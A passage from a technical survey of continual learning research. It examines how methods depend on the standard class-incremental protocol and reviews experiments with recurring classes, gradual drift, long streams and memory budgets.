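$$P_t=(1-\alpha_t)\,P^{(1)}+\alpha_t\,P^{(2)}$$

Under the protocol, $\alpha_t$ jumps from 0 to 1 in a single step. If it instead rises steadily over 1,000 steps, then at step 250 a quarter of the images show cows and horses and the rest show cats and dogs, and no single step marks the end of the first task. Drift can also pass through intermediate states that belong to neither task. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) combines gradual and sudden change in the MNIST-360 stream, which shows the digits one after another while they slowly rotate.

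None of these changes affects the correct answers. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, distinguish two kinds of drift by whether the correct answers change. In a virtual drift, new inputs or classes appear, but the correct answers for earlier examples stay the same. In a real drift, the correct answer for a given input can change. A virtual drift can cause problems even without new inputs or classes. If the stream concentrates on a kind of input that used to be rare, the model's rough approximation there may no longer be good enough.

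Class-incremental tests contain only virtual drift, and the 2026 guide reports that continual learning research rarely studies real drift. Lesort and colleagues describe a model that diagnoses diseases from symptoms. If doctors decide that one disease is really two, the symptoms stay the same but the labels change. In other cases the old answer may become correct again, as when a recommendation system serves a user whose preferences depend on mood.

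Without any of these restrictions, the stream is arbitrary, meaning that $P_1,P_2,\dots$ can be any sequence. Classes, inputs and correct answers may change, recur or overlap in any way. Shuffled data and class-incremental streams are special cases. An arbitrary stream is also more general than a random one. Nasri and colleagues present their random setting as a generalization of the standard scenarios, but it still divides the data into tasks, and the experiments use ordinary image datasets in which an image's label never changes.

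### How methods come to depend on the protocol

Bagus, Gepperth and Lesort (2022), in *Beyond Supervised Continual Learning*, call the usual set-up the "default scenario". It has a small number of tasks with disjoint classes, abrupt changes and, in most cases, known boundaries. They consider these assumptions justified in many applications but worry about benchmark overfitting, where a method succeeds because of features that the test happens to have. Researchers who develop a method on only one kind of stream can make it rely on that stream's regularities without intending to or noticing.

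iCaRL's replay buffer is an example. Herding, its procedure for choosing images, needs the average of the whole class, which iCaRL can calculate because all the images of a class arrive in the same task. If cats return ten tasks later in photographs taken at night, the true average has moved, but iCaRL has only a few dozen of the earlier images from which to recalculate it.

Buzzega and colleagues fill their buffer by reservoir sampling, which doesn't require the data to be divided into classes or tasks. A buffer with room for $M$ examples stores the first $M$. Once it is full, the learner stores the $n$th example in the stream with probability $M/n$, overwriting a randomly chosen old one. Every example so far then has the same chance of being in the buffer. However, rare classes can vanish. With 200 places and a stream of 50,000 images, a class with 100 images will be missing from the buffer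 about two-thirds of the time. Giving every class an equal share of the buffer, as iCaRL does, would protect the rare class and suit a test that covers all classes equally. Reservoir sampling is the better match if the learner will face classes at their natural frequencies.

The output layer of a class-incremental network also tends to follow the protocol, usually gaining one unit for each new class at the start of a task. Lesort and colleagues point out that in this setting an unfamiliar label is enough to reveal a new task, so not telling the learner where tasks begin withholds very little information. Once classes recur, the stream can change without any unfamiliar label. A new class can also appear while everything else stays the same.

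Many methods also use the boundary to decide when to save a reference point. Buzzega and colleagues compare 16 methods, ten of which need to know the task boundaries during training, including iCaRL, LwF, GEM and a version of EWC. LwF copies the network at the boundary because the network has finished learning the old task but has not yet begun to forget it. There is no such moment when the data drifts gradually, because an early copy misses what the network has yet to learn about the old data and a late copy has already lost some of what it learned.

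Their own method, dark experience replay (DER), avoids the problem by storing the network's raw output scores $z$ along with each image that enters the buffer. Later training minimizes

$$\ell_{\text{current}}(\theta)+\alpha\,\lVert z-h_\theta(x)\rVert^2$$

averaged over stored images, where $h_\theta(x)$ is the network's present output for the stored image $x$ and $\alpha$ is a fixed weight. Each image thus carries a small record of the network from a different moment, and no boundary is necessary. However, DER still needs the old answers to remain correct.

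Ordinary replay has the same weakness. Suppose the correct answer for some input changes from A to B, but a share $r$ of the copies in the training batches are old ones with the label A. The average loss on this input is

$$-r\log p_A-(1-r)\log p_B$$

and it is smallest when $p_A=r$ and $p_B=1-r$. If half the copies are old, the network ends up undecided. If more than half are old, it keeps giving the outdated answer. The 2026 guide by Cossu and colleagues warns that replay and penalty methods may fail to converge under real drift because they try to satisfy incompatible demands. It suggests separate network components for conflicting material, which can preserve the old answer without imposing it on the new data.

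In a milder case, the old label is incomplete rather than wrong. *IIRC* (Abdelsalam, Faramarzi and colleagues) introduces a benchmark where a network may first learn an image as "bear" and later see the same image, or a similar one, labeled "polar bear". The network should then give both labels. iCaRL's usual classifier cannot do this because it picks only the nearest class. An unlimited buffer does not solve the problem either, because the old images keep their incomplete labels.

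Some methods build the absence of old classes into the loss. A classifier typically converts its score $s_y$ for class $y$ into a probability by

$$p_y=\frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_c e^{s_c}}$$

With softmax, raising the probability of the correct class pushes down the scores of all the others. If a new task contains no cats, every image in it pushes the cat score down. *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* (2021) introduces ER-ACE, a replay method that leaves old classes out of the softmax sum for incoming images unless they occur in the current batch. The network then has to learn from the stored images how to tell old classes from new ones.

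ER-ACE can still run when classes recur, because a returning class rejoins the sum. But with small batches, it also leaves out classes that are still common in the stream and are absent from that batch only by chance. Bagus and colleagues describe a more direct way to exploit the protocol. During a new task, a loss could penalize wrong predictions of old classes more heavily than other errors, since old classes cannot occur in the new data. On a stream where old classes return, this would bias the network against predictions that may soon be correct.

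### Problems without clear classes or tasks

Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues (2025) go further in *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification*, questioning whether learning problems always divide into classes and tasks. One of the paper's 20 authors is van de Ven, whose three scenarios helped define the standard tests. The paper argues from examples rather than experiments, and asks what would happen if someone applied a well-known method to each example with little adaptation.

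Facial expressions, for example, are commonly described by which of 12 muscle units are active, and a network could predict these with 12 yes-or-no outputs. But iCaRL needs classes whose averages it can calculate. If every combination of active and inactive units counts as a class, there are $2^{12}=4{,}096$ classes, about twice the number of images iCaRL kept for CIFAR-100. With 32 units there are about 4.3 billion, probably far more than the number of images in the dataset, so most classes would have no images to average. Treating all faces as one class would not help, because the average of many different expressions carries little information about any of them.

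Mitchell and colleagues suggest that continuous scales for how excited and how pleasant an expression looks may describe it better. Such scales would avoid the rapid growth in the number of combinations but would remove the class labels that many methods use. The example is a stronger objection to iCaRL's way of choosing images than to replay in general, since reservoir sampling can choose images for replay without classes.

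Weight penalties can fail when only some outputs are permissible. EWC assumes that its penalty is roughly proportional to the rise in the loss on an old task, so a small penalty should mean little harm to that task. Mitchell and colleagues consider a robot arm whose tip must stay on the surface of a sphere to avoid a collision. An error of two centimetres is safe if the tip stays on the surface, but breaks the rule if the tip ends up inside the sphere. EWC keeps the new weights close to the old ones, but its penalty does not ensure that the new outputs stay on the surface.

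Mitchell and colleagues think this problem may be fixable by training in a transformed space where every output corresponds to a permissible position, although someone would have to show that this works in continual learning. Quadratic penalties have a related weakness even in ordinary classification, because they treat the curvature of the loss as constant, while the curvature of the usual classification loss changes with the predictions.

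In another example, a robot pushes a box whose contents it cannot see. It must push along a line through the centre of mass, or the box will turn. The centre of mass can be anywhere within a continuous range, so there is no list of tasks, and the robot has to infer where to push from how the box moves. Suppose the robot gradually meets more boxes that are heavy on the left. Strong distillation on old examples would preserve its poor handling of the few such boxes it met earlier, and so stop it from improving on them. Weak distillation would let it forget how to push the boxes that are now rare. The strength would have to vary from one part of the range to another, and some forgetting would be desirable where the old behaviour was poor.

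The box problem has no distinct tasks, but where they exist, a learner could try to find the boundaries itself by comparing new data with its buffer. The direction of the comparison matters. If the buffer contains tasks A and B and the new data come only from B, nothing is new, but if the buffer contains only B and the new data come from both, A is new. A symmetric distance is the same in both cases. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this asymmetry with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution accounts for samples from another. For a wide and a narrow bell-shaped distribution, it is 2.8 bits in one direction and 20.5 in the other.

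Stored examples may also miss knowledge about rare events. In the strategy game StarCraft II, an early attack by small units called zerglings can win quickly, so players wall off the entrance to their base with buildings. When everyone does this, the attack rarely succeeds, and a buffer of past games may contain hardly any examples that show why the wall is needed.

A young field arguably needs simple tests. In 2021, Cossu and colleagues themselves wrote that continual learning was in its infancy and that simplified experiments were therefore natural. Lesort and colleagues defend such tests by arguing that a benchmark should measure one ability clearly and need not resemble an application. They add that it is easier to see which task a network has forgotten if classes never return. Mitchell and colleagues also credit the standard set-up with being reproducible, transparent and simple.

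These are good reasons to run class-incremental tests, but they do not justify drawing general conclusions from the results. Mitchell and colleagues complain that many papers claim the state of the art in continual learning after testing only incremental classification. The argument that the field is young also becomes less convincing with time. Four years after Cossu and colleagues made it, Ashtekar and colleagues still described the recent growth in continual learning research as mainly class-incremental.

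### Why no learner can do well on every stream

Asking for a method that does well on every arbitrary stream would be unreasonable. Suppose every answer is 0 or 1, and a fair coin decides it independently of the input and of everything that came before. Whatever model $f_{t-1}$ the learner has built from the past,

$$\Pr\left[f_{t-1}(x_t)=y_t\right]=\tfrac12$$

so its expected online accuracy is 50%. A learner with the whole stream in storage and unlimited computation does no better than one that remembers nothing. The coin makes all $2^T$ sequences of $T$ answers equally likely, so 50% is also the learner's average over every possible sequence. If it does better than that on some sequences, it must do worse on others.

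This argument is similar to the no-free-lunch theorems, but simpler. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) describes Wolpert's 1996 version, in which every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible two-class problems. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) gives another version, in which every learner fails on some tasks where other learners succeed. How much these results matter in practice depends on which problems actually occur. The 2023 paper argues that real problems share much of their structure, and that preferring simple explanations is enough to learn from data that are themselves simple.

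The most important structure for continual learning is the relation between past and future. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) compares two learners with the same number of updates and the same batch size. One trains on all tasks so far, as in joint training. The other resets its weights at every task boundary and trains only on the current task. The score is the average error on what comes next, so a learner gains nothing from remembering material that never returns.

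Joint training is the right objective for this score if future tasks come from the same distribution as past ones. Old data then help the learner early in a new task. If the old data conflict with the current task, they also add a bias that lasts as long as the task does. Suppose old data prevent 20 mistakes early in a task but cause one extra mistake in every 100 examples throughout. Using them helps if the task has fewer than 2,000 examples and hurts if it has more. Lanzillota and colleagues call this break-even point the critical task duration. They also tested training on a limited window of past tasks, which did better under controlled drift than using all past tasks or none.

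Lanzillota and colleagues limit their claim to cases where only current performance counts, so their result does not undermine joint training as a reference for class-incremental tests, which score all past classes equally. The result also does not show that storing old data is harmful, since a learner can keep old examples and give them little weight. With unlimited computation, it could keep everything and still adapt.

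Every method needs some assumptions, but it should not need the stream to have one particular structure. Lesort and colleagues ask researchers to state their assumptions clearly, so that others can judge where a method might transfer. Bagus and colleagues add that methods should be tested where the usual assumptions fail. For example, researchers could run the same method, without redesigning it, on a stream where classes never return, on another where they recur unevenly, and on a third where some correct answers change. It would be more serious if the method could not run without boundaries, or lost its whole advantage over plain replay as soon as a class came back, than if its accuracy dropped on the harder streams.

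## How do standard methods fare when classes recur and data drift?

Dropping an assumption of the class-incremental protocol can change the results in several ways. If all the scores change but the methods keep their ranking, the new test is just easier or harder. If the ranking changes, researchers who relied on the old test may have picked the wrong method. If forgetting largely disappears, methods designed to prevent it offer little benefit. Experiments have produced all of these outcomes. Most of these experiments date from before 2025, and the broadest recent comparison appeared in December 2025.

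### Recurring classes

In 2021, Cossu and colleagues argued that class-incremental tests exaggerate forgetting because a class never returns once its task is over. They suggested that replay seems indispensable partly because such a stream contains no repetition of its own. They did not test this experimentally, but cited a 2019 study by Stojanov and colleagues in which networks learned to recognize objects from changing angles. Even a little repetition helped, and with more, accuracy approached that of joint training.

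Hemati, Cossu and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition*, tested class repetition on ordinary image datasets. They divided each class's images into portions and gave every task a fixed number of slots, each holding a portion of one class. With ten digits and five tasks, two slots per task produce Split MNIST, where each digit appears in only one task. Ten slots put every digit in every task, and intermediate numbers repeat digits in some tasks but not all. Each image always appears in exactly one task, so changing the number of slots changes how classes are spread over the stream without changing the amount of data.

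Replay's lead shrank as classes recurred more often, although most other methods needed a lot of repetition to catch up. LwF gained the most. On Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class reduced version of ImageNet, it overtook replay without storing any images. This makes sense because LwF relies on new images, which now included old classes. EWC did best with a very weak penalty, while strong penalties made it perform no better than a network with no protection against forgetting.

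A second experiment used 500 tasks made from CIFAR-100. Once a class had appeared, it had a 20% chance of appearing in each later task, so it returned every five tasks on average. Early in the stream, a network with no protection against forgetting fell to zero accuracy on a class as soon as a task left that class out. Later, it retained more and more of its accuracy between a class's appearances. Its accuracy was about 25 points below replay's after 100 tasks but only 7 points below after 500, while replay with 2,000 stored images had levelled off. Individual images could also recur, so some of the improvement may come from training on the same images many times.

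The average over all classes can hide forgetting of rare ones. Hemati and colleagues also built streams in which 70% of the classes appeared in every task after their first appearance and the other 30% had only a 10% chance of doing so. Final accuracies on CIFAR-100, in per cent, were:

| Method | All classes | Classes missing from the current task |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 49.0 | 7.3 |
| Replay, reservoir sampling | 51.1 | 16.7 |
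| Replay, equal share for each class | 55.3 | 34.5 |
| Replay, larger share for rare classes | 57.8 | 44.7 |
| DER, larger share for rare classes | 63.4 | 51.2 |
| ER-ACE, larger share for rare classes | 58.8 | 65.3 |

The second column shows that the unprotected network had forgotten most of what it had learned about the rare classes, although the first column suggests little benefit from replay with reservoir sampling. Reservoir sampling helps little because it fills the buffer with classes that the stream already repeats. The choice of method also depends on how much rare classes matter. On Tiny ImageNet, the ER-ACE version in the last row scored 28.0% on missing classes, against 2.0% for the unprotected network, but its overall accuracy was lower (22.2% against 29.1%).

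*NeuMoSync* (2026) still describes repetition as a rarely addressed topic, and includes an experiment in which one task keeps returning. None of the existing methods lost accuracy on that task from one return to the next, but most soon stopped improving. The experiment measured accuracy on the training images after two passes over them, so it shows how well networks relearn a task but gives little information about how much they retain between returns.

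### A competition in which the ranking reversed

Hemati, Pellegrini and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition*, describe a 2023 competition on streams with recurring classes. Each stream consisted of 50 tasks of 2,000 CIFAR-100 images. Entrants could not store raw images, although they could keep up to 200 internal representations, and training had to finish within 500 minutes on one graphics processor. After the competition, the organizers ran three of the finalists' methods on an ordinary class-incremental stream of 20 tasks with five classes each. Final accuracies, in per cent, were:

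| Method | Classes recur, mean of three streams | Classes never recur |
|---|---|---|
| HAT-CIR (winner) | 62.8 | 24.3 |
| Horde | 41.1 | 3.4 |
| DWGRNet | 40.9 | 7.6 |
| Replay, 2,000 images | 21.9 | 25.4 |
| Replay, 200 images | 9.9 | 3.7 |
| LwF | 9.8 | 1.8 |
| EWC | 7.1 | 1.7 |
| No protection | 7.8 | 1.7 |
| Joint training | 65.1 | 65.1 |

All three finalists' methods beat replay with 2,000 images by a wide margin when classes recurred, but lost to it when classes did not recur, though the winner lost only narrowly. A researcher who compared them only on the standard test would have had no reason to pursue Horde or DWGRNet.

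The finalists' methods train separate networks or feature extractors on different parts of the stream and combine their outputs at test time. HAT-CIR trained two new networks for each of the 50 tasks. To score a class, it took a weighted average of the outputs of the most recent networks that had trained on that class. If cats appear with trucks in one task and with wolves in another, different networks learn different ways to distinguish cats from other classes. When every class appears only once, there is nothing to average because each class has just one set of networks, which never learned to compare it with classes from other tasks.

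However, the comparison with replay was not a fair test of the underlying ideas, because the replay baseline used a single network while HAT-CIR ended up with 100, and the finalists had designed their methods for streams with repetition. The unprotected network's 7.8% also fell far short of the 500-task result, where a similar network came within 7 points of replay. Recurring classes can therefore greatly reduce forgetting, but 50 tasks of this kind were too few for an ordinary network to benefit much.

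### Gradual change without boundaries

Buzzega and colleagues built MNIST-360 to test what they called general continual learning, in which a method must not rely on task boundaries during training or task labels at test time, and must keep its memory within a fixed limit. The stream shows slowly rotating digits from two neighbouring classes at a time, such as 0s and 1s. After a fixed number of steps, the next digit replaces the lower of the two. The stream goes through all nine pairs three times, but each image appears only once. It leaves out the 9s, which look like 6s when upside down.

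Most methods in the 2020 study needed task boundaries, so the MNIST-360 comparison included only a few replay methods. A network with no protection against forgetting scored 19.1%, and joint training scored 83.0%. With 500 stored images, plain replay reached 65.0% and DER 69.1%. A variant of A-GEM stayed between 28% and 29% at every buffer size. With the largest buffer, DER's lead over plain replay shrank to less than one percentage point.

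MNIST-360 excluded many methods, but it ranked DER, replay and A-GEM in the same order as the standard test. On Split CIFAR-10, again with 500 stored images, they scored 70.5%, 57.7% and 22.7% respectively. Forgetting still occurred on MNIST-360, even though every digit came back twice. Each digit was absent for seven of the nine stages in a round, and 19.1% is slightly less than a network would score if it knew only two of nine equally common digits. Rotation, recurrence and overlapping classes all occur together, so their individual contributions cannot be separated from this result.

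### Photographs in time order

A stream of dated photographs contains real changes that no experimenter had to design. CLEAR, a benchmark from 2021, uses photographs taken between 2004 and 2014 of things whose appearance changed over the decade, such as computers, while the labels stay the same. It compares testing a model on new photographs from the same period as its training data with testing it on photographs from the period that followed. The usual same-period test overstated how well models handled the near future. Drift alone causes this difference in absolute scores, which would occur even if the model forgot nothing.

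*Online Continual Learning with Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) introduced CLOC, a much larger stream of 39 million photographs in time order. The learner must predict which of 712 regions each photograph was taken in. The stream has no task boundaries, regions recur as often as people happen to photograph them, and both the mix of places and the look of the pictures change over the years. CLOC is realistic because it drops most of the protocol's restrictions at once, but this also makes it hard to tell which restriction mattered. Neighbouring photographs often come from the same place, which can inflate online accuracy, and some later methods store the entire stream.

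### Longer and more varied streams

Standard tests are short. Split CIFAR-100, for example, usually has only ten or 20 tasks. In *Infinite dSprites for Disentangled Continual Learning*, Dziadzio, Yıldız and colleagues (2023) used a program that can draw as many new shapes as the experimenter wants to create a stream of 500 tasks with ten shapes each. The learner saw every shape at different sizes, angles and positions. Classes never recurred and the boundaries between tasks were sharp, so the experiment isolates the effect of stream length fairly well.

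All the major types of method declined in accuracy. EWC, synaptic intelligence and LwF deteriorated rapidly after about ten tasks. Replay stayed accurate for longer with a larger buffer, but even with 20,000 stored images its accuracy eventually began to fall. This is unsurprising, since there are 5,000 shapes after 500 tasks, and a buffer of 20,000 images holds an average of only four of each.

Learning to Prompt (L2P), which keeps a large pre-trained network fixed and learns only small sets of additional input vectors called prompts, scored below 60% on the first task after 20 passes over the data, and then got worse. Forgetting cannot explain the low first score, which suggests that the network's earlier training on photographs had not prepared it well for these shapes.

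Dziadzio and colleagues' own method kept improving over the 500 tasks. It stores one picture of each shape in a standard position and trains a network to work out how to move, turn and resize any image to match. This skill is the same for every shape, so new tasks reinforce it. However, the method received the standard picture and the exact size, angle and position for every training image, and photographs don't come with this information. Dziadzio and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept.

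The two research groups' 500-task streams produced opposite trends. When CIFAR-100 classes kept returning, even a network with no protection against forgetting improved over time, whereas every standard method got worse on a stream of ever-new shapes. The datasets also differ, but the comparison suggests that a long stream need not be harmful in itself. Whether later tasks bring back old material or add more to remember seems to matter more.

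In *Batch Model Consolidation*, Fostiropoulos, Zhu and Itti (2023) joined 71 public image datasets end to end to make a long, varied stream with 2,866 classes and 6.8 million training images. To save time, they converted every image into features with CLIP, a network pre-trained on pictures and captions, then trained a smaller network on those features. Classes again never recurred. The table compares final accuracies on this stream, in per cent, with those on ten-task Split CIFAR-100. DER++ is a version of DER that also trains on the stored images' correct labels.

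| Method | Split CIFAR-100 | 71 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 8.5 | 2.1 |
| Online EWC | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| A-GEM | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| DER++ | 27.0 | 19.4 |
| iCaRL | 25.5 | 23.4 |
| Plain replay | 12.4 | 41.4 |
| Batch model consolidation | 66.5 | 70.4 |

DER++ and iCaRL score about twice as much as plain replay on Split CIFAR-100, but plain replay scores higher than both on the 71 datasets. Fostiropoulos and colleagues suspect that the additional losses in DER++ and iCaRL favour recent tasks, but did not test this.

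The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. The Split CIFAR-100 figures for existing methods come from other papers, whose buffers ranged from 1,000 to 5,120 images. On the 71 datasets, the existing methods used the settings from their original papers where possible, and settings chosen for a short stream of small photographs may work poorly on a long one. The researchers' own method, in the bottom row, trains ten networks on ten tasks in parallel before merging them, so at each step it gets data from ten tasks instead of the one an ordinary continual learner gets.

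### Simple replay on language tasks

In 2021, Hussain, Holla and colleagues examined similar questions with BERT, a pre-trained language model, in *Towards a robust experimental framework and benchmark for lifelong language learning*. They began with an existing benchmark of five text datasets, on which the model learned to sort texts by topic and rate reviews. The model used a single output layer for all 38 classes, and its accuracy on each dataset collapsed when training moved on to the next.

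They attribute this mostly to the design of the test. A news article can be about politics and also have a negative tone, but its label gives only the topic, so training penalizes the model for every other answer, including correct ones. With a separate output layer for each dataset, the model averaged 72.7%, close to the 73.7% that an earlier study had reported for joint training. Because separate layers also tell the model which task an example belongs to, the experiment shows only that forgetting nearly vanished once the model no longer had to choose one answer across all tasks, not that false penalties had caused nearly all of it.

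The replacement turns every problem into a true-or-false question. The model reads a text and judges whether a statement about it is true, for example that a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The two possible answers never change, and the model must infer the task from the wording. The main stream had five tasks with 10,000 training examples each, and the model saw every new example once. Replay stored about a tenth of the examples and retrained the model on 100 of them after every 1,000 new ones.

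| Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 68.3 | 12.8 |
| Simple replay | 76.2 | 4.4 |
| A-GEM | 74.3 | 6.9 |
| MbPA++ | 76.5 | 4.2 |
| All tasks together | 77.7 | 4.0 |

MbPA++ is the most elaborate of these methods. It combines replay with a search at test time for the 25 most similar stored examples, on which it briefly adjusts the model before answering. Neither MbPA++ nor A-GEM improved significantly on simple replay on any measure. However, scores varied so much over five runs that even replay's eight-point gain over no protection was not statistically significant, although its reduction in forgetting was. The test could therefore easily have missed a modest advantage for MbPA++.

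The model forgot almost nothing on some of the other streams. In one, it learned to label parts of speech in five languages, one after another. In another, it judged whether one sentence follows from another in five genres of text. The kind of problem stayed the same in both streams while the inputs changed. Forgetting is also milder on images when new classes do not compete with old ones.

### LibContinual: learning in a single pass

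Li, Liu and colleagues (*LibContinual*, 2025) implemented 19 methods in one software library and used it to question three common practices in the field: training many times on each task, counting memory inconsistently, and building tasks from related classes. They first reran the methods under the original conditions. Most results came within two points of the published ones, so implementation errors are unlikely to explain the later findings.

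In the first test, the learner received images in batches of ten and saw each one only once. Final accuracies for some of the methods, in per cent, were:

| Method | Starts from a pre-trained network? | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | No | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| LwF | No | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| iCaRL | No | 16.2 | 3.0 |
| ER-ACE | No | 24.7 | 7.4 |
| DualPrompt | Yes | 76.2 | 62.8 |
| MoE-Adapter4CL | Yes | 79.4 | 86.6 |
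| RanPAC | Yes | 88.1 | 69.7 |

ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other depictions of objects from ImageNet. DualPrompt learns prompts for a fixed network, as L2P does. RanPAC applies a random transformation to the fixed network's features and trains a classifier on the result. MoE-Adapter4CL adds several small trainable modules, called experts, and a router that selects which to use.

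The library's reruns of the original experiments give a rough idea of how much accuracy each method lost with a single pass of training, although Li and colleagues did not design them as a matched comparison. On CIFAR-100, iCaRL's average incremental accuracy fell from 63.7% with its usual training to 19.7% with a single pass, and LwF's fell from 44.9% to 13.5%. RanPAC's final accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 88.1% and DualPrompt's from 83.2% to 76.2%, while MoE-Adapter4CL's barely changed. ER-ACE also lost little, but it was developed for online learning.

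Methods trained from scratch lose the most because they have too little time to learn. A single pass over the 50,000 images of CIFAR-100 in batches of ten allows 5,000 updates on new data, whereas iCaRL originally made 70 passes over its data at each step. Li and colleagues also blame poor fitting for most of the collapse. In 2020, Buzzega and colleagues used 50 passes per task on Split CIFAR-10 to avoid confusing poor learning with forgetting. The single-pass scores are therefore good evidence of how fast these methods learn, but not of how well they retain what they learn.

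The pre-trained methods have an advantage beyond their design, because their networks had already made many passes over large collections of photographs. Dziadzio and colleagues note that the categories in those collections largely overlap with the ones in popular continual learning tests. L2P, for example, reached 79.1% on CIFAR-100 in a single pass here, but had struggled with even one task of unfamiliar shapes. The single-pass test therefore shows whether a network was pre-trained more clearly than it shows how good its continual learning method is.

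### LibContinual: tasks of randomly mixed categories

The second test used five datasets of ten classes each: small photographs, clothing, house numbers, handwritten digits and letters in different typefaces. In the reference version, each dataset was one task. In the other version, Li and colleagues pooled all 50 classes, shuffled them and divided them into new tasks, so that one task might contain dogs, aeroplanes and the digit 7. Classes still never recurred. Only the grouping changed, which makes this one of the cleaner experiments of its kind. Final accuracies, in per cent, were:

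| Method | One dataset per task | Mixed categories | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanPAC | 87.1 | 58.0 | −29.1 |
| InfLoRA | 83.7 | 57.1 | −26.5 |
| DualPrompt | 73.5 | 52.8 | −20.7 |
| L2P | 64.7 | 47.6 | −17.1 |
| ER-ACE | 85.9 | 82.7 | −3.2 |
| iCaRL | 81.2 | 81.8 | +0.6 |
| EWC | 26.2 | 28.7 | +2.5 |
| LwF | 39.8 | 54.9 | +15.1 |
| MoE-Adapter4CL | 52.9 | 76.8 | +23.8 |

When classes recur and data drift, RanPAC drops from second to eleventh place among 20 methods. InfLoRA, which makes small, restricted changes to a pre-trained network for each task, loses almost as much. ER-ACE and iCaRL, which learn from scratch but store images, take the first two places, so pre-training does not guarantee success.

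Li and colleagues suggest that the prompt methods rely on what the classes in a task have in common. A single set of prompts can suit ten kinds of clothing, but it suits a mixture of dogs and digits less well. MoE-Adapter4CL may gain from such mixtures because its router can send dogs to one expert and digits to another. Replay of stored images depends less on how the classes are grouped. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them separately.

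LwF may improve because mixed tasks are more likely to supply some images of each kind, whereas new digits do little to help it preserve what the network knows about photographs. This explanation is simpler than the one Li and colleagues propose, which is that LwF stops the network from specializing too much in one task.

Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance, because several methods' results varied much more from run to run with mixed categories. InfLoRA's standard deviation, for example, rose from about 1 point to 9, though its loss is too large to dismiss as chance. It is also unclear how far the results apply to Split CIFAR-100. Its class order is usually random already, as in iCaRL's original protocol, so a task can contain both animals and vehicles. But all its images are small colour photographs, so its tasks are far more uniform than a mixture of photographs and digits.

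### LibContinual: one budget for every kind of memory

In the third test, which concerned memory, Li and colleagues converted everything a method stores beyond its main network into megabytes. Some methods store images, while others keep features, copies of old networks, prompts or extra modules, and papers often compare their accuracy without putting this storage on a common scale.

For networks trained from scratch, more memory usually meant better results. On CIFAR-10, iCaRL rose from about 35% with 4 MB to 91.4% with 100 MB. WA, another replay method, reached only 82.3% with nearly the same amount. EWC and LwF used little memory but scored near the bottom. iCaRL's 91.4% is less impressive than it sounds, because 100 MB could hold roughly 32,000 of the 50,000 training images, at about 3 kB per uncompressed image. With that many stored, the problem would begin to resemble joint training.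 By comparison, the 2,000 images in the original iCaRL tests on CIFAR-100 would need only about 6 MB.

Additional memory made much less difference to methods with pre-trained networks. RanPAC reached 90.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 16 MB. On Tiny ImageNet, increasing its memory from 16 to 439 MB raised its accuracy only from 88.3% to 89.6%. L2P used over 440 MB but did worse on every dataset than CODA-Prompt, a related method that used less than 4% of that amount. Li and colleagues conclude that the kind of information a method stores matters more than the quantity.

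Leaving the main network out of the memory budget makes sense when two methods use the same one, but it distorts comparisons between the two groups. The vision transformer behind several of the pre-trained methods has about 86 million weights, which take up about 344 MB at the usual four bytes each, more than twice the size of the CIFAR-100 training set. A 16 MB budget for RanPAC therefore omits most of the storage it needs, while a learner with a small network could keep every training image and still use less storage in total.

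## Why limit memory and not computation?

If a training set can take up less space than the network trained on it, a tight limit on stored images needs a justification. Researchers have cited privacy rules, devices with little storage and the limits of biological memory. They also worry that the problem would become trivial if a learner could keep every image. These concerns are reasonable, but they fit poorly with a test that limits stored images but not computation.

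### Privacy rules

Some organizations cannot keep personal data indefinitely. The European Union's data protection law, for example, includes a right to be forgotten. A company that has to delete customers' photographs cannot use a method that keeps replaying all of them.

However, a cap on the number of images does not implement such a rule. A buffer of 2,000 photographs may still contain faces and keep them for years. Deletion rules determine which photographs must be deleted and when, but herding and reservoir sampling don't take these requirements into account. To test a method for this use, an experimenter could require it to delete particular images at particular times, or ban stored images altogether.

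Prabhu, Cai and colleagues caution in *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* (2023) that even a complete ban on storing data would not by itself protect privacy, because networks memorize some of their training data. Haim and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training images from a network's weights alone. Methods that reduce forgetting may make this problem worse, because they are meant to preserve what the network learned from images that are no longer stored.

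Verwimp and colleagues, who counted the storage limits in 77 papers, treat erasure as part of a separate problem, model editing. The simplest way to remove the influence of a person's data from a network is to retrain the network from scratch without that data. This takes a lot of computation and requires all the other data, so a company that has discarded its old data cannot do it. A storage limit can make it harder to comply with an erasure request.

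### Small devices and brains

Privacy is also a reason to train a model on the device that collects the data. Verwimp and colleagues cite a robot vacuum cleaner that sent images of people's homes, some of them sensitive, back to the manufacturer for labelling. A robot that learned at home would not need to send the images, but it would have little storage.

A device with little memory would also have little computing power. Verwimp and colleagues note that small devices typically restrict both, and that on the smallest ones, reading and writing memory can take up to about 99% of the energy budget. Harun, Gallardo and colleagues, in *How Efficient Are Today's Continual Learning Algorithms?*, accept that storage may not matter in industry but does matter for robots, phones and headsets, which must also learn quickly with limited computation. A test meant to represent such devices should therefore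 limit both memory and computation. iCaRL's 2,000 stored images would fit on almost any phone, but its 70 passes over the data at each step might take too long.

The comparison with brains has a similar weakness. It does not show that engineers need methods that use little memory, because they can add disks to a data centre. People cannot add storage when they run out, and how a learner copes with that limit is a legitimate scientific question. But brains also run on very little energy, which would be an equally good reason to limit computation.

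### Is the problem trivial without a limit?

Storing every image and retraining, which Rebuffi and colleagues dismissed as trivial, is simple but takes a lot of computation. Suppose data arrive in ten equal groups, and after each group the operator retrains from scratch on everything so far, always with the same number of passes. The training covers $1+2+\dots+10=55$ groups' worth of data, compared with ten if the model trains on each group only when it arrives. For $T$ groups, the total is $T(T+1)/2$, so with 100 groups retraining takes about 50 times as much computation as training on the new data alone.

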